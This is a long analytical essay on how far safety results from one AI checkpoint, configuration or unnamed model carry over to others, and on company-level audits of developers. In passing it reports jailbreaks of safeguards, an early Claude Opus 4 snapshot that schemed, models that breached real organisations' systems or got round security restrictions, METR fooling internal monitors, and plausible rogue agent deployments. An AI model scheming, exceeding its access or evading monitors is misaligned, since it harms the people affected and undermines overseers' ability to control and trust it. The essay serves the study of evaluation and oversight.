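A proxy result can also cover a different configuration of the same checkpoint. OpenAI's "Pro" models use the same underlying model as the ordinary version but work on each answer several times in parallel. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI called its safety results for gpt-5-thinking "strong proxies" for gpt-5-thinking-pro and did not rerun those evaluations on Pro. It did run its biological tests on Pro, because parallel computing can raise scores and the ordinary model was already near the threshold for high risk.

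The exception fits the arithmetic above, since a developer whose model is near the threshold can't ignore a small gain. There is also a reasonable argument for the general rule. Anyone with access to the ordinary model can ask it the same question twenty times and have another model choose the best answer, so a thorough test of the ordinary model should already cover most of what Pro adds. The argument holds only if the testers did something similar rather than trying each question once.

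OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026 with a system card for Thinking only. That month, critics objected that OpenAI had published no safety results for Pro, which they said was probably the best model available for several dangerous kinds of work, including biological research. They had noticed the problem after accidentally running a biology benchmark on an earlier Pro model, GPT-5.2 Pro, which scored noticeably higher than they expected from the ordinary version.

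The critics later corrected part of their account, acknowledging that GPT-5.4 Pro was probably the same model with extra software around it and that OpenAI had followed this practice since at least o3-pro. They also couldn't know whether OpenAI had tested Pro privately. They still objected that nobody outside the company could check whether Thinking was a good enough proxy for Pro.

The next card supplied some of the missing evidence. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published on 23 April, OpenAI again described the ordinary model's results as strong proxies for Pro, but added that it had tested Pro separately in cases where it judged that the extra computing could materially affect the risk or the safeguards needed. OpenAI had already made a similar exception for GPT-5, so the timing is weak evidence that the criticism had any effect.

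Three of the tests show how the proxy performed:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI's reference line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge relevant to making biological threats | Below 80 per cent | 81.67 per cent | 80 per cent, the experts' consensus score |
| General biochemistry, compared with GPT-5.4 Thinking | 32.32 per cent, a gain of 1.35 points | 39.26 per cent, a gain of 8.29 points | A gain of 30 points |
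| Professional hacking challenges | At the top of the scale | Not run | None stated |

On biochemistry, Pro's gain was about six times as large as the ordinary model's, so the ordinary model's result was a poor guide to Pro's score. But both gains were far below the 30 points at which OpenAI had decided in advance to investigate further, so either result would have led to the same decision.

On practical knowledge, someone who applied the ordinary model's result to Pro would have concluded that Pro did worse than the experts, when it did slightly better. This made no difference to the safeguards, because OpenAI was already treating GPT-5.5 as high risk in biology. A margin of 1.67 points on one test also wouldn't mean much by itself. Still, a developer should run the test again in this situation, and OpenAI deserves credit for doing so and publishing the number.

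OpenAI skipped the hacking challenges for Pro because the ordinary model had already scored close to the maximum. That was a sensible way to save money, but a test with so little room for improvement can't show whether Pro is better at hacking, so the missing score shouldn't count as evidence that the two models are equal.

### When an earlier version gives a lower bound

The cases so far mostly concern capability, where results from an earlier checkpoint can provide a lower bound. If the February checkpoint of Tern 2 solves 20 per cent of the hacking challenges, the March release can probably solve at least that many, provided that the training in between did not remove any skills. Further training in following instructions normally meets this condition. The condition is less safe to assume if the developer has trained the model to forget dangerous material or compressed it to run more cheaply.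 The old score may then be too high, so it gives no lower bound until somebody tests the new version.

Zvi's objection matters because the claim that a released model is *not* dangerous needs an upper bound on its capability. An earlier, weaker checkpoint's failure on a test provides that bound only when combined with an argument about how much capability the model could have gained since then.

Developers can get better evidence from a proxy by choosing one that is stronger than the release in the relevant way. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute a checkpoint that refused fewer requests, along with one close to the launch version. If testers cannot get dangerous help from the checkpoint that refuses less, that is stronger evidence about the release, provided that reducing the refusals has not damaged the model's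 other skills. The same reasoning applies to the tests without safeguards that STREAM recommends.

Safeguards are different because they don't improve steadily as training continues. A later checkpoint may refuse more harmful requests than an earlier one, or fewer, so an earlier refusal rate gives neither a lower nor an upper bound on the later one. In the o1 card, scores moved in both directions between o1-preview and o1. On StrongReject, a test of resistance to known jailbreaks, the score rose from 0.66 to 0.72. On jailbreaks written by human red teamers, the share of safe responses fell from 0.96 to 0.94, and on a set of difficult harmful requests it fell from 0.934 to 0.92. The falls are small and might be noise, but the figures don't justify assuming that the newer version is at least as safe as the older one.

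The same is true of classifiers and other filters, which a developer can change within hours. The UK AI Security Institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against misuse for hacking and found a universal jailbreak, a single method that worked on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied. Experts took six hours to develop it. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, but the institute could not verify the final set-up because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

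The institute's finding is conclusive about the configuration it attacked. For the final configuration, which customers received, the main evidence in the card is OpenAI's statement that it blocked all the verified high-severity hacking jailbreaks from OpenAI's separate red-teaming campaigns. That is useful, but OpenAI already knew about those attacks when it prepared the launch. We would need a new attempt by skilled attackers to know how long the final version would resist them.

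From 2 to 9 April, SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, tested two pre-release checkpoints of GPT-5.5 with the biological content filters switched off. The later checkpoint beat all the expert scores on tests of biological knowledge. Both checkpoints consistently recognised high-risk requests and declined to give detailed practical help. The knowledge result is very likely a lower bound for the released model, but that model differed slightly from the checkpoints, so the refusal result needs a new test. SecureBio planned to rerun its evaluations on the released model and report any differences, which is the right response and one that more outside testers could adopt.

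Several other organisations tested what OpenAI called a "representative" checkpoint of GPT-5.5. They included CAISI, the UK institute and Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems. The word "representative" implies the middle two steps of the proxy argument, that the differences were small and that they did not matter, but readers still don't know what the differences were. A sentence listing them would be more useful.

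### Bad results on a version that nobody released

Proxy results can make a released model look more dangerous than it is, as well as safer. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its system card reported that Apollo Research had advised against deploying an early snapshot of the model because of how much scheming and deception it found. Anthropic trained the model further before releasing it, but some news outlets reported the finding as if it were about the released model.

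Apollo measured a tendency, which further training can strengthen or weaken. Its result on the early snapshot is evidence that at least one version of Claude Opus 4 schemed at a high rate. The result can't show how often the released version schemes, and a good result on an early snapshot couldn't have shown that the release was honest either.

The finding was still worth publishing because it showed that Anthropic's training could produce a model with this problem, which is a good reason to test the final version carefully. It would be a pity if the news coverage led developers to withhold bad results on early snapshots. Adding the words "early version" to the headline would have made it accurate.

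### Old models in new system cards

System cards usually compare a new model with its predecessors, and the predecessors' scores can also be proxy results. A reader may assume the score under "GPT-4o" describes the model as OpenAI launched it, or as they remember it. But OpenAI explained in the o3-mini card that comparison scores came from the latest versions of models still in use.

Scores can differ greatly between versions of the same model. One test asks a model to act as a maths tutor that must not reveal the answer, even when a user tries to trick it. In the o1 system card, GPT-4o passed 33 per cent of the time when the instruction came from the system message. In the o3-mini system card, eight weeks later, it passed 62 per cent of the time. In the meantime, OpenAI had trained GPT-4o to give system messages priority over users' requests. The score for o1 was 95 per cent in both cards.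 Comparing o3-mini with the old GPT-4o figure would have greatly overstated o3-mini's advantage over the GPT-4o then in use.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, states the warning more clearly. The scores published at a model's launch reflect the version evaluated then, while the comparison scores in the new card may reflect later versions. OpenAI also advises against comparing the new results with most scores from older cards, because its policies, graders and test sets have changed. GPT-5.5's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to medical questions, are nonetheless identical in its own card and in Astra's. The comparison doesn't identify the GPT-5.5 snapshot, so readers can't tell whether OpenAI retested the model or reused the old scores.

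The Astra card also has a dated change log at the top, a great improvement on the footnotes in the o1 card. By the end of September it had entries for three days:

- On 9 September, OpenAI clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model, and added that seeing no failures in these tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings. It also rewrote a section on how the model reasons about being graded or monitored, and removed a chart from it.
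- On 22 September, it corrected Astra's HealthBench scores, because the original tests had used a wrong configuration. It added an appendix on two more models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, and noted that it had updated some of the alignment tests, with Astra's results on the new versions in the appendix.
- On 29 September, it added an appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra.

The HealthBench correction shows that results can be wrong even when they are attributed to the right model. The tests were run on Astra, but for nineteen days the published scores came from a faulty set-up. The card's health section now contains only the corrected figures, so anyone who quoted it in early September may have used numbers that are no longer there. A citation of a system card should therefore include the date of the version consulted, just as a test result should include the date of the test.

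The additions also make it harder to say what "the Astra system card" covers. It began as a document about one model and now includes two others and a product, dots. Dots run on Astra, so Astra's results are relevant to them, but an agent that works continuously has more opportunities to go wrong than a model that answers one request at a time. To apply an Astra result to dots, OpenAI has to state what the product adds and explain why that doesn't matter for the test in question.

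## The view that findings can be published without naming the systems

If testers show that an AI system can break into a company's network, the company should strengthen its network whichever system it was. The finding is that at least one system can do this, which stays true even if only the testers know which one. Leaving out the name also prevents anyone from mistaking a result from one checkpoint for a result about a later one.

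### Why evaluators leave names out

A developer that fears seeing its product named beside a bad result may allow a test if promised anonymity, and the public learns more from an unnamed result than from no test. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) describes evaluations as voluntary and subject to company discretion, and says evaluators without an existing relationship with a company have limited access. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) also depended on companies' agreement, as Computer Weekly reported in *UK AI Safety Institute to open San Francisco branch*.

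This argument is an inference from how access works. AISI comes close to making it in *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which describes information from pre-release testing as commercially sensitive and says AISI uses code names for companies and for each pre-release exercise. But the code names are meant to keep information secure during testing, and AISI doesn't connect them with what it publishes afterwards.

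Anonymity might also avoid pointing attackers to the weakest system, though this too is an inference. AISI withholds details of its high-risk tasks to prevent misuse, and MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds AI benchmarks, keeps its attack prompts private to avoid helping malicious users. Both give these reasons for hiding their methods, not the names of systems.

The argument about attackers is fairly weak for public chatbots with obvious flaws, because anyone can try a well-known attack on all of them in an afternoon. It is stronger for a flaw that took experts hours to find, at least until the developer fixes it. Even then, an evaluator can delay publication instead of permanently withholding the name. The research organisation FAR.AI evidently thinks comparison is worth the risk, since it launched a ranking of safeguards in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

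AISI itself gives one reason, that it wants to show trends. It also says it publishes only some of its results because they often contain sensitive material. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* lists proprietary and national security information among the things AISI restricts. A developer's identity might fall under one of these headings, but AISI doesn't say so.

### Colour names and trial benchmarks

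AISI's first technical results came from tests in April 2024, according to its *Fourth progress report*. AISI (2024) published them in May, referring to the five language models, which the public already used, as Red, Purple, Green, Blue and Yellow. It gave each developer detailed findings on its own model. Tech.eu's *AI Safety Institute releases LLM safety results* (2024) pointed out that readers knew neither the models' names nor whether AISI had tested the latest versions.

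The need to secure access doesn't explain much here, because the models were already public and AISI's attacks used only standard requests. (AISI may have been thinking of its access to later models.)

Colour names do let readers follow one system across tests. Green did slightly worse than human experts on chemistry and biology questions and completed fewer than 10 per cent of short software tasks, while Purple and Blue completed 20 to 40 per cent. Green also answered up to 28 per cent of AISI's private set of harmful questions without any attack. So one of the less capable models was also the most willing to help with harmful requests. Readers couldn't have learned this from a separate average for each test.

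However, the colours didn't make clear which models each claim covered. AISI wrote that all the models it tested were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks, but it charted jailbreak results for only four of the five, leaving out Yellow. AISI's *Early lessons* described its published results as covering four models, so an outsider can't tell whether "all" meant four or five.

MLCommons also began with anonymous results. In April 2024 it released version 0.5 of a safety benchmark, with ratings for more than a dozen unnamed systems. *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (AIwire, 2024) explains that these were included to validate the approach. Leaving the systems unnamed is easy to defend in this case, because the question was whether the benchmark worked. In December MLCommons released version 1.0, called AILuminate, with public safety grades for more than 13 systems, both overall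 and for specific hazards (*Shining a Light on AI Risks*, AIwire, 2024).

MLCommons returned to anonymity for a newer benchmark, *Jailbreak T2T Benchmark v0.5*, which measures how well systems resist jailbreaks. It tested public systems from leading vendors and removed their identities from the results. MLCommons lists the anonymity as a limitation of the draft, along with grading errors too frequent for high-stakes decisions. It planned version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026. Waiting until the grades are reliable before naming the companies seems fair to them.

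But MLCommons also draws conclusions about AI systems from the draft. It reports that none of 39 models resisted jailbreaks well enough to match its ordinary safety rating. Without the models' names or the attack prompts, outsiders cannot rerun the test on any of the models.

### The *Frontier AI Trends Report*

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025, covers two years of research on more than 30 systems. AISI says the report doesn't aim to compare specific models or developers. Until then, AISI had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. If it had been required to name the systems, it might therefore have published a much shorter report, or none.

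The report doesn't use colour names. Many of its charts show the best result any model had achieved by each date. This is a sensible way to show how fast the leading systems are improving, and most readers don't need to know which company was ahead in a given month.

Even for trends, it matters which version AISI tested. The charts place each model at its original release date, but for some models released before 2025, AISI tested a later checkpoint. If the later checkpoint was better, the chart shows the improvement too early, so AISI warns that it may be underestimating the pace of progress in places. It also tested some checkpoints before public release, or with different safeguards from the public version. Readers can't tell which results these caveats apply to.

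Three claims in the report differ in how much a missing name matters:

| Claim | Form | What a reader can check | What only AISI or the developer can check | A decision it can support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested | Universal, over an unpublished list | Whether public systems can be jailbroken too | AISI knows the full list and the attacks; a developer can check the attack on its own system | Adding protections beyond the model's own safeguards |
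| "Model B" took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another model | Comparative, with both systems unnamed | The arithmetic | AISI knows which systems it compared and whether the tests were alike; a developer knows what safeguards its own system had | Asking developers with weak safeguards to do better |
| In 2025 AISI tested the first model that could complete expert-level cyber tasks | Existential, with a claim to be first | Whether a public model can do similar tasks | AISI knows the model, the tasks and all its earlier results; the developer knows who could use the model | Strengthening computer networks |

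### Jailbreaks in every system

An outsider has almost no way to refute the claim that AISI found a universal jailbreak in every system. A researcher who spent a month trying and failing to jailbreak Tern 2 wouldn't have refuted it, because Tern 2 may not be on AISI's list, or AISI may have found an attack that the researcher missed. AISI also doesn't say how many systems it tried to jailbreak, since its figure of more than 30 covers its research as a whole.

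The claim is still useful to anyone deciding how much to trust safeguards. AISI has skilled attackers and has worked with the leading companies, so a developer that says its next model can't be jailbroken should have to provide strong evidence. In the meantime, a government planning for biological misuse shouldn't assume that a chatbot will always refuse. AISI later jailbroke GPT-5.5, which is one named example of the pattern.

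The systems can differ in how weak they are, because some universal jailbreaks are much harder to carry out than others. An attack that takes minutes and one that takes a team of experts all day both count as universal jailbreaks, but far fewer people can carry out the second.

### Forty times the effort

AISI tested two leading systems, released six months apart, for biological misuse and compared the effort needed to get past their safeguards. On the first, an expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known vulnerability. On the second, Model B, the work took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and required a new attack.

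The cause of the difference is less clear. The government's press release, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, says the time increased "between model generations". Many readers would take this to mean that safeguards improved in general, or that one company's new model was much better protected than its old one. AISI doesn't say that Model B replaced the other model, or that the same company made both.

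The 40-fold gap could also come partly, or even mostly, from the choice of companies. Elsewhere in the report, AISI shows that two recent models from different companies needed very different amounts of expert time, also for biological misuse. It warns that progress on safeguards can look rapid or very muted depending on which systems it measures. Naming the models, or just stating whether the same company made both, would help to settle the question.

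The label "Model B" doesn't help readers follow the system through the report either. A chart on persuasion also has a Model B, and AISI doesn't say whether the two are the same system.

The comparison shows that at least one system withstood an expert for more than seven hours. A regulator can use that to reject a developer's claim that nobody could build stronger safeguards, but a hospital can't use it to choose between two chatbots.

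### The first expert-level cyber tasks

AISI uses "expert-level" for tasks that typically require at least ten years of experience in cybersecurity. The claim that a model completed such tasks for the first time in 2025 means both that this model could do them and that no model AISI had tested earlier could. The press release slightly weakened the first part by describing a task that required "up to" ten years of experience.

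A missing name matters least when the advice would be the same whichever system was tested. For example, a bank that learns that AI systems are beginning to do expert-level hacking should fix its software faster, whether the evidence came from a system built by OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

Other decisions do need the name. A government has to know which model is dangerous before it can restrict access to it, but the UK government can ask AISI. The government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) says that AISI's findings feed into its regular work with companies and national security partners. Those left without the name are mostly customers, outside researchers and other governments. Because AISI tested some models before release, they also can't assume that an unnamed model was available to the public.

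### Named evaluations in 2026

AISI has since published evaluations of named models. In spring 2026 it reported that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of AISI's multi-step cyberattack simulations. On 28 September it reported that, in simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks (attacks on a target through software or suppliers it relies on) more often than earlier OpenAI models.

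Naming the systems lets other people act on these findings as well as repeat the tests. Customers can ask OpenAI what it has changed, and OpenAI can publicly dispute the result if it thinks AISI made a mistake.

In May AISI went further and distinguished between two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. The newer one completed one simulated network attack in six of ten attempts and another, which no model had solved before, in three of ten, ARY News reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. Like the claim about expert-level tasks, this is a claim that some system can do something, backed by a recorded result, but here readers know which system it was. If AISI had written only "Mythos Preview", readers might have credited the result to the checkpoint it had tested a month earlier.

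These evaluations are some evidence against the access argument, since AISI was still testing OpenAI's newest model months after publishing results on GPT-5.5 by name. The evidence is limited because OpenAI and Anthropic may have agreed to be named, and AISI's publications might not show whether another company had refused to be tested.

AISI could make its next trends report easier to check without naming every system. It could use the same code name for each model throughout the report and say when two models come from the same developer. It could also publish the names of closed models after their developers retire them, when attackers would gain little from knowing them.

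### Incidents involving unnamed models

Developers also leave models unnamed when they report on their own incidents. On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) names two of the models, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Mythos 5, and describes the third as "an internal research test model". All three ran without the classifiers and monitoring that Anthropic uses on its public models.

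The most reassuring result came from the unnamed internal model, which Anthropic also calls its latest. It stopped when it realised that its target was real. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that it had reached a real system, and Mythos 5 noticed signs that its surroundings were real but concluded it was still in a simulation. Anthropic says this pattern is consistent with more advanced models behaving better, but that it would need more tests to be confident. The evidence for improvement therefore depends heavily on a single run of the one model that outsiders can't identify.

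Readers can check whether Opus 4.7 is still in use by looking for it among Anthropic's products, but they can't look up an "internal research test model". Anthropic's staff might still use that model, or the company might have retired it or released it under another name. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, which is reassuring about those models but doesn't tell readers what protections staff have when they use an internal one. Anthropic was discussing a review in which METR would see all the transcripts and have some access to the models, so METR could learn more than the public.

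Later accounts can omit model names even when the developer provides them. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* kept all three descriptions. The AI-generated summary in OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) refers only to "Claude AI models", which a reader could take to mean the whole family.

OpenAI had published a similar disclosure on 20 July. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model that could work on its own for very long periods and had got round security restrictions during internal use. OpenAI identified the model only as the one that had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a problem in geometry, about two months earlier. One of the incidents left a record on a public code-sharing site, so outsiders can confirm that something happened without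 knowing which model did it.

OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it further, added monitoring, and then restored limited access for staff. Readers can therefore tell that OpenAI was using at least one such system in July. They can't tell which, because OpenAI wrote that it could restore access to "models with long-horizon capabilities", in the plural. If the model from the incidents was among them, the extra training had presumably made it a different checkpoint. OpenAI also wrote that it had seen no serious circumvention of safeguards since access resumed. That claim covers every model in the group for the whole period, and only OpenAI can check it.

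A developer may have good reasons to keep an unreleased product's name private, and an internal model may not have a public name. The developer could still give the model a permanent code and state, with a date, whether it is in internal use, withdrawn or on sale. Anthropic has promised to update its post if any details change, so it could add the third model's product name there if it releases that model.

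## The view that the developer should be assessed rather than the model

A company's staff often use a model before its customers can, and some models are never released. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed an internal system called "Model 2". It appeared to be more powerful than Mythos, the company's top model, but there was no plan to release it, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Outsiders who test models only at release would never test Model 2, even if Anthropic's staff used it every day.

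A company's systems also share safeguards. In Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, the company described a monitor that looks for misbehaviour by the coding agents its staff use. For more than 90 per cent of employees, it ran on at least a tenth of the agents' code edits and commands. A weakness in such a monitor affects every model working under it, and a test of any one model would probably miss it. METR looked for weaknesses in Anthropic's monitoring directly. One of its researchers spent weeks working inside the company, playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort. (METR thinks a current model would find this very hard, because monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the plan almost at once.)

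Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make the fullest argument for assessing the company in *Frontier AI Auditing*. They describe "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor correctly finds that the flagship product is well controlled but misses a riskier system elsewhere in the company. Security can be similarly uneven, as when a developer protects its public service well but leaves its stored weights poorly protected. Brundage and colleagues conclude that auditors should treat the whole company as the most important unit, even when an audit covers only part of it.

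Developers still mostly organise outside testing around models. The Frontier Model Forum, their industry body, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm claims about "frontier models", and leaves broader auditing out of its guidance. It does discuss "holistic reviews", in which outsiders check the whole argument from test results to a safety conclusion. But it warns that these reviews describe one point in time, and that documents record how a company intended its safeguards to work, which may differ from how they work in practice. Both warnings apply even more strongly to a review of a whole company.

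### From a company to its fleet

"This developer has good safety practices" is a claim about the developer, not about any AI system. Suppose an auditor visits the developer of Tern in June and concludes that none of its systems could carry out a serious cyberattack unaided. That conclusion covers all nine systems in the fleet, but the auditor has tested only one, the staff research version that does not refuse requests.

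The conclusion could still be sound if the auditor has a complete list of the systems in use over a stated period and a reason to think that the tested system was the most dangerous one on it. The arithmetic is the same as for a proxy result, except that the tested system's margin below the danger line has to cover the most by which any other listed system could outperform it. If the staff version is the best of the nine at hacking, that amount is zero and one test covers all nine.

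This reasoning works best for capabilities, which usually rise and fall together across a developer's models. The system with the worst safeguards may be a less capable one, such as last year's Tern 1, which few people maintain. Anthropic handled this sensibly in its February report when assessing help with known chemical and biological weapons. It examined the most capable model under its stronger protections, Claude Opus 4.6, and the most capable under its weaker ones, Claude Sonnet 4.

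The period an assessment covers matters because a developer's models change quickly. Anthropic's February report also covered the risk that AI might greatly speed up research, including research on AI itself. When METR reviewed that section, it added a footnote limiting both the section and the review to Opus 4.6 and less capable models (METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*). By then Anthropic had a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, which the footnote excluded.

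Even a very large review is hard to interpret without a scope like this. After Claude models broke into three organisations' systems during tests, Anthropic said it had reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs. Rep. Casar's office published a follow-up letter asking which models, time period and types of evaluation those runs covered, and whether Anthropic could now affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. Anthropic can't support that claim by citing the number of runs, because an incident in an unreviewed run would make it false.

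### METR's two exercises in 2026

METR carried out its first company-level exercise in February and March 2026, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and to private information, such as how their staff used them. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises what it concluded about "rogue deployments", meaning groups of AI agents that run on their own without human knowledge or permission:

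- The companies' internal agents plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment.
- They could not have hidden one of significant scale from an active company investigation, or kept one going against a high-priority effort to shut it down.
- More robust rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

METR used six benchmarks, eight open-ended tasks, and incidents from public reports, its own tests and the companies' private disclosures. It also studied how well the companies could monitor their agents. This let it combine evidence on what the agents could do, what they tended to do and what the companies would notice. METR considers periodic exercises like this much more promising for assessing misalignment than the usual assessment of one model at its public release.

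The first two findings need different evidence. One capable agent with a motive is enough to show that a small rogue deployment was plausible somewhere. METR's summary refers only to agents "at AI companies", so a reader can't tell whether it was equally plausible at all four. The reassuring finding has to hold for every agent at all four companies. It might not cover a stronger model that one of the companies had but METR did not see, and it doesn't cover developers that took no part.

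METR's page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second exercise, from August to October. On 5 November, METR published findings on Anthropic from the same months. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that METR had studied about eleven weeks of internal data and interviewed employees. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and thought AI itself explained much of the increase.

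This result depends partly on models that customers can't use. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), Zvi points out that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise continued at its old rate. The internal models don't fit that account. The estimate is still very uncertain, ranging from about 1.3 to 3 times the earlier rate.

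Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted much of the report. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them by saying that the details are commercially sensitive and might show other companies how to go faster, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reported. Those are serious reasons, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement, and METR's own team had some disagreements about the findings. METR takes no payment for its assessments, which helps its credibility, but it depends on developers for access, and some also give it free use of their models.

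### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic now publishes its own company-level claims. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the rules it sets itself for managing catastrophic risks, took effect in February 2026 and requires regular Risk Reports, which Anthropic expects to publish every three to six months. The February report assessed the company's activities as a whole, including models it runs only internally, and was "not scoped to a single AI model". Anthropic rated the risk from novel chemical and biological weapons as "low". It rated the risks from known chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI models and automated research as "very low", adding "but not negligible" in some cases.

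An appendix to the report lists Anthropic's models and notes who uses each kind and how capable it is. It names three current commercial models and groups the rest into categories. Anthropic describes its observations of the three named models' alignment as broadly reassuring, but its evidence on the rest is uneven. For Claude Gov, a line of models for national security work, Anthropic had evaluated a version based on Sonnet 4.5 and listed the alignment of the others as "unknown". It had not evaluated models that it or its customers had fine-tuned, or the small models it uses for narrow jobs such as detecting misuse.

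Anthropic explains that many of these models pose little risk because they are weak or see little use. That is a fair reason to spend less time on them. But the explanation also uses the original models as a proxy for their fine-tuned versions, assuming without a test that the two are about equally capable. The overall rating is best read as a judgement based mainly on Opus 4.6, plus a reasoned guess about the rest.

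METR (2026) concluded that the section on automated research did not adequately support its rating of the risk as "very low". Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered weak evidence, for reasons including its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR also thought that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before it could fully automate it. These criticisms show why an outsider should read a developer's assessment of itself, though they don't show that the risk was high.

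In the second report, published on 14 August, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment from "very low" to "low" after incidents in cybersecurity tests. Anthropic wrote that its arguments "likely still support" the lower rating and that it had raised the rating because of uncertainty, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The report describes the company as of 15 July, so it does not cover Claude Opus 5, a major model that Anthropic released between that date and publication.

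Anthropic disclosed more than it had to. Zvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, was initially sceptical of the company's risk reports but came to welcome them, presuming that it isn't silently leaving out its worst problems. Only an outsider with access could test that presumption.

### What four levels of audit would establish

Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as one in which an independent third party with deep, secure access to private information verifies a developer's claims about safety and security, and evaluates its systems and practices against relevant standards. By this definition, Anthropic's Risk Reports are claims for an auditor to check, and testing through the public version of a product doesn't count as an audit.

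They propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how much the auditor takes on trust. The third column of the table below shows how each level applies to systems that the public can't identify.

| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor could say about unnamed systems | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | "We found no evidence that the one internal system we tested can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack." | Every other system, and anything the company got wrong in its own account |
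| AAL-2, moderate | Months; $1 million or more | "We tested several systems, confirmed that they match the ones in use, and found that staff followed the release rules in the cases we sampled." | Systems outside the sample, undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; possibly several million dollars a year | "We could see every major training run and deployment, and records of computing power show no hidden run above an agreed size." | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring itself |
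| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; possibly several million dollars a year | "The company kept to the agreed limits, even if we assume that it was trying to deceive us." | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

An AAL-1 audit supports an existential claim, or a negative result about one system. Brundage and colleagues say it reveals relatively little about the company as a whole. An auditor can't properly support a claim about every major system until AAL-3, the first level at which the auditor can independently discover systems missing from the company's list. The auditor does this through compute accounting, which tracks how a company uses its computing power. Training a large model takes a lot of computing power, so an unexplained gap in the records may point to a model the company didn't list.

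In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if companies and funders invested soon. They recommended that audits of frontier AI begin at AAL-1, and that the leading companies aim to reach AAL-2 soon. So for now, readers should expect even a good audit to take the company's list of systems partly on trust. (Several contributors to the paper work for organisations that assess AI systems or might sell audits, though this doesn't make the distinctions between levels any less useful.)

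Their rules for audit reports ask auditors to state the risks covered, the level of assurance and anything left out, with reasons such as a refusal of access, but don't explicitly ask them to list the systems examined in the section on scope. They come closer in a separate proposal for "live" certificates. Each certificate would specify the model version, safety settings and deployment route it rests on, and would lapse or drop to a lower level if any of these changed materially. Ordinary audit reports should include that information too, with code names where the company needs secrecy.

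### How other auditors state their scope

Auditors outside AI have dealt with the same problem for decades. ISAE 3000 is the international standard for assurance work other than financial audits and reviews, such as checking a company's environmental claims. A report under ISAE 3000 must identify its subject matter and the criteria the auditor applied. "We audited Tern's developer" would meet neither requirement, but "We examined whether the nine systems listed in the appendix met the developer's published release rules between 1 January and 30 June" would meet both.

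The standard also separates "reasonable" assurance, in which the auditor states that the subject meets the criteria, from "limited" assurance, in which the auditor does less work and states only that they found nothing to suggest otherwise. Quoting a limited conclusion as proof of compliance overstates what the auditor concluded.

SOC 2 is an American type of report on how a company protects its customers' data and keeps its service running. Management writes a description of the system, and the auditor gives an opinion on whether the description is fair and the controls are suitable. In a Type 2 report, the auditor also tests whether the controls worked over a stated period. If Tern's management describes only the app and the programming interface, the opinion doesn't cover the staff research tool, and the auditor can give a clean report without looking at it. Management can also leave out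 a supplier, such as a cloud host, as long as the description says so.

SOC 2 reports still help customers who read the description of the audited system. But the phrase "SOC 2 audited" on a company's website is misleading because it seems to describe the whole company. A SOC 2 report also isn't designed to test whether a model would help someone make a weapon, since its criteria concern things like security, availability and privacy. A developer that cites one as evidence that its model is safe is citing an assessment of a different subject and a different property.

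### HireVue and its auditor

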